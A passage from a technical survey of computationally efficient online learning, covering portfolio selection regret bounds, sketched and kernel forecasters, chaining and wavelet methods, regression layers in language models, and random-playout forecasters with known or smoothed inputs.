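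Cover's universal portfolio is the average of all constant rebalanced portfolios, each weighted by the wealth it would have earned so far. This is equivalent to dividing the money evenly among them at the start and never moving money between them, so the final wealth is the average of theirs. In the example, this average is about 135, which gives a regret of about 1. In general, the regret is guaranteed to be at most (d − 1) log(n + 1), or 4.6 here. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses a sharper bound for two assets, ½ log(n + 1) + log 2, which is 3.0. For large n, no investor can guarantee a regret below about ((d − 1)/2) log n, as Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022) recall in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*.

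Computing the average on a grid takes time of order n^d, which is too slow for more than about three assets. Kalai and Vempala (2002), in *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios*, replaced the grid with random walks, which made the time polynomial in both d and n. But Jézéquel and colleagues calculate that this method still takes d⁴(n + d)¹⁴ steps per round, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10^46 for ten assets and 1,000 rounds. They attribute the far smaller figure in some papers to a factor missing from a citation.

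### Fast methods and large gradients

The online Newton step needs only a d-by-d matrix for portfolios too, but its regret is of order Gd log n, where G bounds the size of the gradient, −x/(w·x). The gradient can be huge. If an investor has 1% of their wealth in one asset and all the others become worthless, the gradient's component for that asset is −100.

The quadratic approximation is then inaccurate for portfolios that did well. An investor who had held only the surviving asset would have 100 times as much money, so their loss is lower by log 100 ≈ 4.6. With β = 1/2, the quadratic approximation gives a loss that is 2,351 higher. For the approximation to stay below the true loss, β must be at most about 0.02.

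van Erven, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, object to assuming a bound on G. The investor must either rule out violent price changes, which defeats the purpose of a guarantee for every sequence, or keep a minimum share in every asset, however badly it performs. Forcing the gradients to be small by mixing in an even split gives regret of order d√(n log d) at best, according to Mhammedi and Rakhlin (2022), in *Damped Online Newton Step for Portfolio Selection*.

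An algorithm can avoid the assumption and still run fast if √n regret is acceptable. Soft-Bayes (2017) has regret of order √(dn log d) for any returns and takes time of order d per round. *Online Self-Concordant and Relatively Smooth Minimization, With Applications to Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) proves nearly the same regret bound for a method that replaces each loss with its tangent and adds a log barrier, a penalty of −log w_i for each asset i.

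Ada-BARRONS, from *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (2018), was the first reasonably fast method to achieve regret polynomial in log n without a bound on G. Its regret is of order d² log⁴ n, but its running time per round grows with n. The paper also mentions a conjecture that optimal regret may be impossible with only order d work per round.

### The log-barrier conjecture

van Erven and colleagues asked whether a simpler method was already optimal. In each round, it chooses the portfolio that minimises

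past loss − λ Σ_i log w_i

With λ = 1, the penalty is equivalent to adding d rounds, and in each of them only one asset keeps any value. Newton's method solves the problem in about d²n steps per round, which is feasible for thousands of rounds.

They suspected that the method's regret for arbitrary returns was of order d log n, but they could prove only a bound of d(log n)^(d+1). Two special cases supported their conjecture. If exactly one asset retains any value each round, the method coincides with a universal portfolio. If the returns take only k different values, its regret is of order k log n.

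*Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios* (Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale, 2022) disproved this conjecture. In its construction, the opponent steers the investor towards an even split over one subset of the assets, then makes every asset in that subset worthless for a run of rounds. The opponent repeats this for all 2^d − 2 subsets, and each adds regret of order log n. A more careful version forces regret of order 2^d log n log log n. With ten assets, the number of subsets contributes a factor of 1,022, whereas the conjecture allowed a factor of ten. The construction needs more rounds than some polynomial in 2^d, so the method may still do well in shorter games.

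### The methods of 2022

The same paper introduces BISONS, the first method whose regret is polynomial in log n and whose time per round is polynomial in d, up to logarithmic factors. BISONS keeps the quadratics of the online Newton step but sets β to order 1/(d log n), however large the gradients are. The quadratics can then fail to approximate the loss of a portfolio with a large share in an asset of which the investor once held very little. BISONS therefore adds a reward for holding an asset whenever the investor's share in it reaches a new low, and restarts when the approximation is about to fail. By then the reward has offset all the regret since the previous restart, so only the rounds after the final restart count toward the regret.

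Mhammedi and Rakhlin achieved a similar speed by changing Ada-BARRONS, which refits to all past data in every round to determine when to restart. Their method avoids this step by running about log n copies with different starting times and combining them as experts. Each copy takes one Newton step per round instead of fully solving its optimisation problem.

Jézéquel and colleagues instead repaired the log-barrier method. Their version, VB-FTRL, adds a multiple of

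½ log det(second derivatives of the past loss plus barrier)

which steers the investor away from portfolios that did well only within a narrow range of shares. The term comes from approximating Cover's weights with a Gaussian. In linear regression the weights are exactly Gaussian, and the potential of exponential weights contains a log-determinant for the same reason. VB-FTRL has regret of at most 30(d − 1) log(n + 16d), which is optimal up to a constant. But the past losses do not collapse into a matrix, so the method stores every past return and takes about d²n steps per round.

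The last column gives the value of each regret formula, without its constant, for ten assets and 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Regret | Time per round | Formula for d = 10, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio, by sampling | d log n | d⁴n¹⁴ | 92 |
| Exponentiated gradient | G√(n log d) | d | 152 G |
| Online Newton step | Gd log n | d³ | 92 G |
| Soft-Bayes | √(dn log d) | d | 480 |
| Ada-BARRONS | d² log⁴ n | d^2.5 n | 720,000 |
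| BISONS | d² log² n | polynomial in d | 8,500 |
| Mhammedi and Rakhlin | d² log⁵ n | d³ log² n | 6.6 million |
| VB-FTRL | d log n | d²n | 92 |

(Exponentiated gradient is a version of gradient descent that multiplies the shares instead of adding to them.)

An investor who always splits the money evenly has regret of at most n log d, about 23,000, so two of the formulas give no useful guarantee for a game of this length. Constants also matter. VB-FTRL's proved bound is about 2,490, against 83 for the universal portfolio. Soft-Bayes runs much faster than VB-FTRL, and if its constant is 1, its guarantee is also better until about half a million rounds. Even a regret of 83 allows the investor to fall behind by an average of 0.8% per round, which would be a large shortfall for someone trading daily.

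### Whether either gap has closed

In portfolio selection, no one appears to have attained regret of order d log n with time per round independent of n. The gap for logistic regression also appears to be open.

AI has made progress on a neighbouring problem, online inverse linear optimisation, where a learner infers someone's hidden linear objective from their choices. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) gives a learner whose regret has the optimal order √d. Colosseum, an automated system built on Gemini 4, found the entire proof. The learner's fast variant takes about d² log n operations per round on average, and it is also open for this problem whether the dependence on n can be removed entirely.

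## High-dimensional and nonparametric function classes

The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster's d-by-d matrix becomes impractical in high dimensions, such as when the inputs are counts of 100,000 different words. Smooth functions are harder still, because no finite list of parameters describes them all. In both cases, a practical forecaster must discard some of what the exact method would keep, and its regret depends on what it discards.

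### Gradient steps

Online gradient descent avoids the matrix by keeping only a weight vector w, which it updates after each round:

w_{t+1} = w_t − 2η(ŷ_t − y_t)x_t

If w becomes longer than the comparison class allows, the forecaster shortens it. Each round takes time of order d. Suppose that B = 1 and the inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1. Then the slope of the loss is at most 4, and setting η = 1/(4√n) keeps the regret to at most 4√n in any dimension.

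When d is large, the 4√n bound can be smaller than the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth bound for many rounds. Ignoring constants, if d = 1,000, d log n falls below √n only after about 400 million rounds. The matrix that Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth uses is helpful much sooner if the inputs lie mostly in a few directions. Its bound then shrinks, because it depends on the eigenvalues of Σ x_t x_t', while 4√n stays the same.

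For other curved losses, the online Newton step can take more than d² operations per round. When its weights leave the allowed region, it must find the nearest allowed point under a distance measure that changes every round, which takes time of order d³ in practice. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) gives a method that corrects the weights only when they leave a larger ball, which happens at most about √n times. With d = 1,000 and a million rounds, this reduces the total from about 10^15 operations to about 5 × 10^12, with regret still of order d log n. Gradient descent would need about 10^9.

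### Sketching the matrix

A sketch replaces the d-by-d matrix with m rows of length d, where m might be 10. *Efficient Second Order Online Learning by Sketching* (Luo, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a variant of the online Newton step. The exact method uses αI plus the sum of gg' over past rounds, where g is a rescaled gradient and α > 0 is a constant. The sketched method uses αI + S'S, where S holds the m rows. The inverse can be computed from S and an m-by-m matrix, so predicting and updating take time of order md.

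Their main method for maintaining S is called Frequent Directions:

1. The last row of S is always empty, and the new gradient goes there.
2. The method rotates the rows so that they are perpendicular, without changing S'S.
3. It subtracts the smallest squared length from the squared length of every row, which empties one row again.

For example, let m = 2 and let S hold one direction with squared length 9. If a perpendicular gradient with squared length 4 arrives, the old direction's squared length falls to 5 and the new direction is dropped. If the new gradient instead has squared length 16, it replaces the old direction and its squared length falls to 7. Over time, S retains mainly the directions that recur in the data.

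For square loss, let C bound the outcomes and the predictions of the comparison function f. Luo and colleagues bound the regret by

(α/2)|f|² + 4C² m log(1 + T/(mα)) + 4C² mΩ_k/((m − k)α)

for every k below m. Here T is the squared length of all the rows in the final sketch, and Ω_k is the squared length of all the rescaled gradients outside their k strongest directions. The last term is the price of sketching. With k = m/2 and the best α for the first and last terms, these two add up to 4C|f|√Ω_k. If a fixed share of the gradients lies outside the main directions, Ω_k grows in proportion to n, and the regret is of order √n again.

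The table gives the bound for C = |f| = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and 10,000 rounds. It assumes that the eigenvalues of the gradient matrix fall as 1/i² and sum to 20,000, their largest possible total.

| Sketch size m | Logarithmic term | Penalty and sketching error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 | 277 | 324 |
| 10 | 98 | 188 | 286 |
| 20 | 170 | 136 | 306 |
| 100 | 576 | 62 | 638 |

A smaller sketch misses more directions, which adds regret. But the regret bound also includes a logarithmic term for each row of the sketch, so in this example the bound is smallest near m = 10. Gradient descent has a regret bound of 400 in the same game.

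In experiments, Luo and colleagues used a different sketch, Oja's algorithm, which performed better but has no regret guarantee. They generated artificial data with 100 variables and stretched them along ten random directions, each a mixture of all the variables. A sketch of size 10 kept the error almost constant as the stretching grew, while AdaGrad, a gradient method with a separate step size for each variable, got worse. On real data, sketching clearly helped on 5 of 23 datasets, but AdaGrad did better on most. Rescaling each variable first let the sketched method beat AdaGrad on most datasets, but most of the gain came from the rescaling. A sketch of size 10 then added little and ran about 11 times slower than AdaGrad.

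Frequent Directions always underestimates the matrix, because step 3 only subtracts. Later methods add the subtracted amounts back. *Efficient Preconditioned Optimization Methods with Frequent Directions* (2026) reviews sketches for methods related to AdaGrad and finds a similar tradeoff between regret and speed. One, ADA-FFD, takes time of order md per round, but its regret bound can grow as n^(3/4). Another, S-ADA, takes time of order m²d per round, and its regret bound grows with d.

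### Kernels and effective dimension

Kernel methods extend linear regression to nonlinear functions. A kernel k(x, x') measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. The comparison class contains all functions that are linear in these features. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x'|²/(2σ²)), these functions are very smooth.

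The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster still works, because its prediction depends only on inner products. The eigenvalue bound for linear regression carries over too. If λ_1, λ_2, ... are the eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix of similarities between inputs, the regret against any f is at most

λ|f|² + B² Σ_k log(1 + λ_k/λ)

as Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2019), in *Efficient online learning with kernels for adversarial large scale problems*, show. The number of features does not appear. Its place is taken by the effective dimension,

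d_eff(λ) = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + λ)

which counts an eigenvalue as almost 1 if it is much larger than λ and almost 0 if it is much smaller. If the eigenvalues are 1,000, 100, 10 and so on, each a tenth of the last, the effective dimension at λ = 10 is about 2.5, however long the list. Up to a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most λ|f|² + B² d_eff(λ).

For any bounded kernel, the effective dimension d_eff(λ) is at most a constant times n/λ, so choosing λ near √n gives regret of order √n up to a logarithmic factor. For the Gaussian kernel with d variables, the effective dimension grows only as (log n)^d.

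The computation per round grows because the best-fitting function is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the past inputs, and each round adds a coefficient. Round t takes time of order t². Running 10,000 rounds therefore takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, which is feasible, but a million rounds take about 3 × 10^17, and the kernel matrix then has 10^12 entries.

### Projection onto a small subspace

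Jézéquel and colleagues run the same forecaster but allow it to use only functions in a subspace of dimension m. Each round then takes time of order m². For a fixed subspace, the regret bound rises by

nB²μ(μ + λ)/λ²

where μ measures the worst fit: among all unit directions outside the subspace, it is the largest sum of squared inner products with the inputs' features. With λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, μ must be about 0.0001 to keep the extra regret near B². The subspace must therefore be very accurate, but for some kernels a small one is enough.

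For the Gaussian kernel, the subspace can be fixed in advance. It is spanned by the monomials of total degree at most M, each multiplied by a Gaussian factor. If M is large enough, the logarithmic part of the regret bound rises by at most half. With λ = σ = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and 10,000 rounds, the theorem requires M = 19. This gives 20 functions for one variable, 210 for two and 1,540 for three. For five variables it gives 42,504, which is more than the number of rounds, so the exact forecaster needs less computation.

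For other kernels, the forecaster builds the subspace from kernel functions centred on selected past inputs, which is called Nyström approximation. It adds each new input with a probability that is higher if the current subspace represents that input poorly. If d_eff(λ) is at most (n/λ)^γ for some γ between 0 and 1, the best regret is of order n^(γ/(1+γ)), and the forecaster attains it once m reaches n^(2γ/(1−γ²)). With fewer selected inputs, the regret is of order n m^(1/2 − 1/(2γ)).

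For γ = 1/4 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, these formulas give a regret of 112 with m = 20 points, 28 with 50 points and 6.3 with 136 points. Adding more points doesn't improve the rate further. With 136 points, a round takes about 18,500 operations, compared with up to 100 million for the exact forecaster. But if γ exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.41, the required m exceeds n and the approximation saves no time. Earlier approximations had worse trade-offs; one restarted whenever it added a point, which multiplied its regret by the number of points.

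On the first million examples of SUSY, a physics dataset, the fixed subspace with M = 2 used only 190 functions. In ten minutes on a desktop computer, it matched the classification error of a specialised method that used 10,000 points. This result tests the projection but not the worst-case guarantee, because the real-data experiments used ordinary kernel ridge regression and an M far below the value that the theorem requires.

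### Why a list of smooth functions fails

A kernel fixes one notion of smoothness. For a class such as all functions from [0, 1] to [-1, 1] with slope at most 1, one could instead list enough functions to approximate every member within 0.01. To build the list, one can cut [0, 1] into 100 intervals and round a function's value at each midpoint to a multiple of 0.01. The first interval has 201 possible values. From one interval to the next, the rounded value can rise one step, fall one step or stay level. The list therefore has 201 × 3^99, or about 3 × 10^49, functions, and exponential weights would have to update a weight for each of them.

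If the choices in each interval were independent, the list would be a product set, and the forecaster could run a separate game with 201 experts in each interval. That would solve the computing problem, but the regret from using a net is still of order √n here, while the optimal regret is of order n^(1/3).

### The chaining algorithm

Gaillard and Gerchinovitz solve both problems by using exponential weights on a coarse net and gradient steps for the finer corrections. Their general algorithm is intractable, but for functions on [0, 1] with slope at most 1, a partition of the interval makes it fast. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, the coarse scale is γ = n^(−1/3), about 0.046, and the algorithm works as follows:

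1. It cuts [0, 1] into about 22 intervals of length γ and plays a separate game in each.
2. In each interval it starts with about 44 constant predictions, spaced γ apart between −1 and 1.
3. It adds corrections to each constant. The first level halves the interval and allows a correction of up to γ in each half. The second level halves the pieces again and allows up to γ/2, and so on for nine levels.
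4. Each correction is a weighted average of its largest and smallest allowed values. After a round, a gradient step changes the weights, but only for the pieces that contain the input.
5. Exponential weights combines the 44 corrected predictions into one.

The regret of the gradient steps is small because the corrections are small. For a single piece, it is proportional to the size of the correction times the square root of the number of rounds in that piece. Level m has 2^m/γ pieces with corrections of up to 2γ/2^m, so the whole level contributes at most about

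(2γ/2^m) × √(n × 2^m/γ) = 2√(γn/2^m)

Each level contributes less than the one before, and the total is of order √(γn) = n^(1/3). Gradient steps would give too much regret at the coarse scale, where a correction can be as large as 1 and the same formula gives √(22n), about 470. At this scale, exponential weights uses the curvature of the loss, and its regret is about (1/γ) log(1/γ), with no factor of √n. γ is the critical scale from the analysis of minimax regret.

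The regret is of order n^(1/3) log n, a factor of log n above the optimum. Each input falls into one piece per level, so the forecaster updates about 44 × 9 ≈ 400 corrections per round. In general, the number of updates per round grows as n^(1/3) log n, and storage grows as n^(4/3) log n.

Gaillard and Gerchinovitz give explicit constants only for the general algorithm, and these are large, with 50B² multiplying the coarse entropy and 120B multiplying the fine part. For this class and B = 1, the bound is about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, while always predicting 0 loses at most 10,000. Over a million rounds the bound is about 23,000, which is useful. They note that clipping would reduce the constants to 8 and 48, which lowers the bound over 10,000 rounds to about 1,500.

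Smoother functions should be easier to predict, and the algorithm extends to them by replacing constants with polynomials. If the slope changes at a bounded rate, the regret falls to order n^(1/5) (log n)^(3/2). But the forecaster must then list polynomials with finely spaced coefficients, and its time per round grows as n^4.8. With 10,000 rounds, that is more than 10^19 operations per round, so the method is too slow to run even though its running time is polynomial.

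### Trees and wavelets that adapt

The chaining algorithm also requires the slope bound as an input. *Minimax-optimal and Locally-adaptive Online Nonparametric Regression* (Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2024) removes this requirement with a chaining tree. The root covers the whole input space, and each node's children divide its region into equal cells with half the side length. Every node stores one number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers on the path from the root to the smallest cell containing x_t. After each round, the algorithm updates every number on the path with a gradient method that sets its own step size.

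A tree has about (log₂ n)/d levels, so 10,000 rounds with one variable require about 14 updates per round instead of 400. However, gradient steps at the coarse levels ignore the curvature of the loss, which raises the regret with one variable from order n^(1/3) to order √n. With three or more variables, the tree attains the optimal regret against functions of bounded slope, which is of order n^(1−1/d) with or without curvature.

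To recover the faster rate for one variable, Liautaud and colleagues start new trees in every cell of a larger tree, using about 2B√n different starting values per cell. A weighting method combines the trees whose cell contains the current input. Without knowing L, the forecaster achieves regret of order L^(2/3) n^(1/3) against a function with slope at most L. Time per round rises to order √n log² n.

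This forecaster can also adapt to the function's shape by using small cells where the function is steep and large ones where it is flat. L in the bound then becomes an average of the local slopes. Suppose the slope is at most 8 on one eighth of the interval and at most 0.1 elsewhere. The average is about 1.1, so for n = 10,000 the leading power is about 23, whereas the overall slope bound of 8 would give 86.

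Piecewise constant predictions do not benefit from smoothness beyond a bounded slope. Liautaud and colleagues (2025) replace them with wavelets, which are short waves at many positions and scales. If a function has smoothness s, stopping its wavelet expansion after J levels leaves an error of order 2^(−sJ). Ignoring constants, ten levels leave an error of about 0.001 for s = 1 and 0.000001 for s = 2. The basic forecaster takes gradient steps on the coefficients of the few wavelets that overlap the input. Its regret is of order √n whenever s exceeds d/2.

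A second version combines many copies with different starting points and reaches the optimal regret of n^(d/(2s+d)), up to logarithms, for s of at least d/2. With one variable and s = 2, this is n^(1/5), or about 6.3 for 10,000 rounds. The method also adapts to smoothness that varies from place to place. For example, the function x^1.5 has unbounded curvature at 0 but is smooth elsewhere, and for evenly spread inputs the regret exponent lies between 1/5 and 1/4. Running the copies takes a lot of computation because they use a grid of spacing 1/√n for each coarse coefficient, so their number grows as a power of n that increases with the number of these coefficients.

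The table compares the methods for one variable and functions with slope at most 1, omitting constants and the logarithms from self-tuning steps.

| Method | Regret | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining on a partition | n^(1/3) log n | n^(1/3) log n |
| Chaining tree | √n | log n |
| Trees in every cell | n^(1/3) | √n log² n |
| Basic wavelet forecaster | √n | log n |

If the constants were equal, n^(1/3) log n would exceed √n until n reached about 25 million, so the simple tree may be better in games with fewer rounds.

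For functions of d variables with smoothness s below d/2, the optimal average regret guaranteed for every sequence is of order n^(−s/d), whereas independent noisy data allow a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 1, d = 3 and 10,000 rounds, these are 0.046 and 0.025, ignoring constants. Averaging an online forecaster's past predictors and applying its worst-case bound therefore does not give the best rate for independent data. Liautaud, Gaillard and Wintenberger (2026), in *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch*, obtain that rate by analysing the random data directly. Their wavelet forecaster clips unusually large gradients, and its guarantee holds with high probability without requiring the noise level to be known.

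### Regression inside language models

Some language models now use online regression as a component, an approach called test-time regression. A transformer, the standard design, keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead compresses the past into a matrix W of fixed size. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and it learns W by linear regression to map each key to its value. The layer later retrieves information by multiplying W by a query vector.

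DeltaNet, a recurrent design, updates W with a single gradient step on the squared error:

W_t = W_{t−1} − β_t(W_{t−1}k_t − v_t)k_t'

where β_t is a step size that the model computes from the token. *MesaNet* (2025) instead uses the matrix that minimises the total squared error on all past pairs plus a penalty, with less weight on older pairs. This is ridge regression with forgetting. The layer does not invert a matrix for every token but solves a linear system approximately with an iterative method, conjugate gradients.

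The exact solution improves the benchmark scores only slightly. The table gives average scores in percent for two groups of benchmarks reported in *MesaNet*. Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting to the gradient step.

| Layer | Average of four benchmarks | Average of eight others |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 40.2 | 49.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 40.8 | 49.7 |
| Mesa | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Attention to the last 4 tokens only | 25.5 | 47.8 |

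The eight benchmarks in the last column are a weak test of memory, since a model limited to four tokens at a time does almost as well on them. On the other four, where memory clearly matters, the Mesa layer scores 0.4 points higher than the plain gradient step but 0.2 points lower than the gradient step with forgetting. A transformer scores 42.2 on the same four.

The Mesa layer also needs more computation than DeltaNet. If keys and values have 128 entries each, multiplying W by a vector takes 16,384 multiplications. DeltaNet needs about three operations of this size per token: one to compute the error, one to update W and one to answer the query. The Mesa layer updates a second matrix as well, and each iteration of its solver adds another operation of the same size. With 20 iterations, it would do about eight times as much arithmetic per token as DeltaNet.

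We cannot tell from regret bounds which layer is better, because the layer receives each value before it computes the output for the query. Training also adapts the keys and values to whichever update the layer uses. For example, a model trained with gradient steps can learn nearly perpendicular keys, for which a gradient step does almost as well as the exact solution.

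## Using known or random future inputs

The fast forecasters described so far each rely on the structure of a particular comparison class. For a class without such structure, the worst case over trees of future inputs is the slowest part of the optimal forecaster to compute. A forecaster with information about those inputs can avoid this computation, and it needs little more than a routine that fits functions in F to data. For example, a shop that predicts sales from the day of the week and its planned discounts knows its inputs months ahead. In this section B = 1, and the functions in F take values in [-1, 1].

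### Random playout

The simplest case is absolute loss, |ŷ_t − y_t|, with known inputs and outcomes of +1 or −1. The loss then equals 1 − ŷ_t y_t, which is linear in the prediction. Balancing the two outcomes gives a conditional value of 1 plus the average of the two values that can follow. Averaging over two outcomes is the same as tossing a coin, so working backwards from the last round turns every future outcome into a coin toss:

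V(h_t) = n − t − E min over f in F of [Σ_{s≤t} |f(x_s) − y_s| + Σ_{j>t} |f(x_j) − ε_j|]

Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir (2011), in *Efficient Transductive Online Learning via Randomized Rounding*, call the resulting rule the Minimax Forecaster. Its regret is exactly the Rademacher complexity of F on the known inputs,

R_n = E max over f in F of Σ_t ε_t f(x_t)

The average contains a separate fit for every sequence of future signs, but one random sequence per round is enough:

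1. Toss a coin for each future round and attach the result to that round's input.
2. Fit F to the past data, the invented data and the current input with outcome −1, and record the smallest total loss.
3. Do the same with outcome +1, keeping the coin tosses.
4. Predict half of the first loss minus the second.

(The formula in the paper omits the factor of one half, so if F contained a single function f, the forecaster would predict 2f.) This method is known as random playout, after the practice of judging a move in a board game by finishing the game with random moves.

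Suppose a game has three rounds, the functions are the constants −1 and +1, and the first outcome is +1. In the second round, the forecaster predicts 1 if its coin for the third round shows +1, and 0 if it shows −1. The exact minimax prediction is the average, 1/2. If the second outcome is +1, the random prediction has a loss of 0 or 1, which averages to 1/2, the same as the loss of the exact prediction. The average loss also matches if the outcome is −1, because the loss is linear in the prediction. Over the whole game, the regret exceeds R_n by more than √(2n log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.

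Threshold functions show how much it helps to know the inputs. When the opponent can choose inputs freely, it can force a regret of n. When the forecaster knows 10,000 inputs in advance, R_n is only about 160, and each fit takes one scan through the sorted inputs. The forecaster doesn't need to know the order in which the inputs arrive.

### Other losses, and the problem with square loss

Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir extend the method to any convex loss with bounded slope. After each round, their R² Forecaster computes the slope of the loss at its prediction, tosses a coin biased according to that slope, and gives the result to the Minimax Forecaster as the outcome. The bias depends on the prediction, which depends on earlier random draws, so the argument for using a single draw no longer holds. The R² Forecaster therefore averages a number of draws proportional to n in every round, and Cesa-Bianchi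 and Shamir "make no claim that it is a practical algorithm".

Rakhlin and colleagues returned to one draw per round by keeping the real past losses. If the slope of the loss is at most L, the forecaster draws signs for the future rounds and gives each function the score

A(f) = L Σ_{j>t} ε_j f(x_j) − Σ_{s<t} loss(f(x_s), y_s)

It then predicts

ŷ_t = [max over f of (A(f) + L f(x_t)) − max over f of (A(f) − L f(x_t))] / (2L)

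This balances the two steepest possible slopes, +L and −L, just as the earlier formula balanced two outcomes. The prediction is a best response to the particular signs drawn, so the guarantee survives averaging over them. The expected regret is at most L R_n. (Rakhlin and colleagues use 2L in the score and get twice this bound, but their argument also works with L.)

Square loss on [-1, 1] has slope at most 4, so random playout with one draw per round has regret at most 4R_n. For thresholds and 10,000 known inputs, that is about 640. But thresholds produce only 10,001 different patterns on those inputs, and treating each pattern as an expert gives regret at most 2 log 10,001, or about 18. Random playout does not achieve this smaller bound because it uses only the slope of the loss, not its curvature.

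For richer classes, the list of patterns becomes too long for exponential weights to run. A class of VC dimension 10 can have about 3 × 10^33 patterns on 10,000 inputs. Exponential weights would keep the regret below about 155 if it could run. Random playout needs only two fits per round and has regret of order √(dn), where d is the VC dimension.

A method with both advantages would have to handle the means μ_j in the generic forecaster. Under square loss, the invented outcome in round j is μ_j + 2ε_j, and the worst μ_j can depend on all earlier signs. Drawing one sequence of signs isn't enough to find these means, and setting them to zero invalidates the proof. No efficient way to choose them for a general class appears to be known.

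### When the inputs are a known set

In transductive learning, the learner is given the inputs in advance. For binary classes, Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir achieved regret of order √(dn), the same growth as in ordinary statistical learning. This improved on the bound of order n^(3/4) √(d log n) that Kakade and Kalai proved in 2005.

The method can also work when the forecaster knows only a larger set from which the inputs will come. Suppose a website predicts film ratings in a table of m users and m films, and each round asks for a different entry. The forecaster doesn't know which entries will come up, but it can play as if it will have to predict all m². The comparison class contains tables with a limited trace norm, which favours tables that a few patterns of taste can explain. For a trace norm of order m, the regret is of order m^(3/2), so the guarantee becomes useful after about 32,000 ratings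 when m is 1,000. Standard gradient methods need on the order of a million ratings, which is the whole table.

For real-valued functions, *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* proves that a class is learnable with known inputs and absolute loss exactly when its fat-shattering dimension, defined on fixed lists of inputs instead of trees, is finite at every scale. The class of functions on an interval with total variation (total movement up and down) at most V has regret of order √(Vn), up to logarithmic factors. The general upper bound comes from a minimax argument that gives no algorithm, but random playout attains it whenever F is easy to fit. For the bounded-variation class, each fit under absolute loss is a linear program.

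### Imperfect forecasts of the inputs

A utility has forecasts of future weather, not the weather itself. The same paper gives the forecaster a predictor that revises its forecast of all remaining inputs after each round. If the predictor gets the next input wrong n^p times, the regret is at most of order

n^p × (regret with known inputs over n^(1−p) rounds) + √n log n

up to further logarithms. The first term is what a forecaster would pay if it restarted after every error and the errors were evenly spaced. For functions with V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this term is about 100 with no more than a single error, 316 with 10 errors and 1,000 with 100, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the predictor is poor, the regret is still no worse than the optimal worst-case rate, but for functions of bounded variation that rate is linear in n.

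Forecast temperatures are almost never exactly right, so the paper also counts only errors larger than some ε. This works when the functions in F have bounded slope. With a slope of at most 10 and ε = 0.001, ignoring the smaller errors adds about 100 to the bound over 10,000 rounds.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster that receives K candidate inputs for every round before the game starts, one of which will be right. The forecaster generates random outcomes for all the candidates in future rounds. Its guarantee still holds with the unused candidates included, because adding inputs with random signs can only raise the complexity that the forecaster uses as its relaxation. However, the extra candidates increase the regret from √(dn) to √(dnK). A forecaster without a computational limit could keep the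 regret to order √(dn log K), up to logarithms in n, by listing the patterns of F on all Kn candidates.

### Smoothed inputs

If the forecaster has no candidates, it may still be able to draw some. In smoothed online learning, the opponent chooses a probability distribution p_t in each round, using everything that has happened so far, and nature draws x_t from it. The outcomes remain arbitrary. The distributions must be σ-smooth with respect to a base distribution μ, which means that for every set A of inputs

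p_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ

The number σ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/σ is the concentration limit C from the earlier results on linear regression. At σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from μ. As σ approaches 0, the opponent becomes free to choose any input.

Thresholds become learnable under this restriction. To defeat the forecaster, the opponent must keep placing inputs in an interval where the remaining thresholds give different predictions, and this interval halves each time. If μ is uniform on [0, 1] and σ = 0.01, the interval is shorter than 0.01 after seven halvings, so every permitted distribution puts some probability outside it.

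More generally, a smoothed input behaves like one of several draws from μ. Suppose we take K draws from μ and accept each draw x with probability σp_t(x)/μ(x), where p_t and μ now stand for densities. An accepted draw has distribution p_t, and the chance of accepting none is (1 − σ)^K. With σ = 0.1 and K = 200, this chance is less than one in a billion. The forecaster can therefore draw 200 candidates from μ for each round and act as if the input were among them.

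This explains why making the computation efficient increases the regret so much here. Listing patterns on the candidates gives a regret of order √(dn log(1/σ)), up to logarithmic factors in n. Random playout on the same candidates gives √(dn/σ), because K is about 1/σ.

### The computational gap when μ is known

*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* extends the regret rate achievable with unlimited computation to real-valued functions. For a class whose fat-shattering dimension grows more slowly than α^(−2) at scale α, the regret is of order √(n log(1/σ)), up to logarithmic factors in n. The paper also gives two methods that use an optimisation oracle. The improper method has regret of order √(n/σ) for these classes, but calls the oracle about √n log n times per round. The proper method calls it once per round and has regret of order √(dn/σ) for classification and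 n^(2/3)/σ^(1/3) for regression.

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of calls for real-valued functions to two, with regret of order √(dn/σ), where d is now the pseudo-dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension. But each call can be large, because their algorithm draws 100 log n/σ candidates for every future round. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the first call has to fit about 92 million invented data points.

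For binary classification, a single call per round gives a better result. In each round, the forecaster draws about N inputs from μ, gives them random labels, adds them to the real past data and predicts with the best-fitting function. The random examples disturb the fit, which adds about √(dN) to the total regret, but they also make it less sensitive to each new data point. The remaining sensitivity adds about √(d/(Nσ)) per round. Over n rounds, the two terms balance at N = n/√σ, where the regret is about √(dn)/σ^(1/4).

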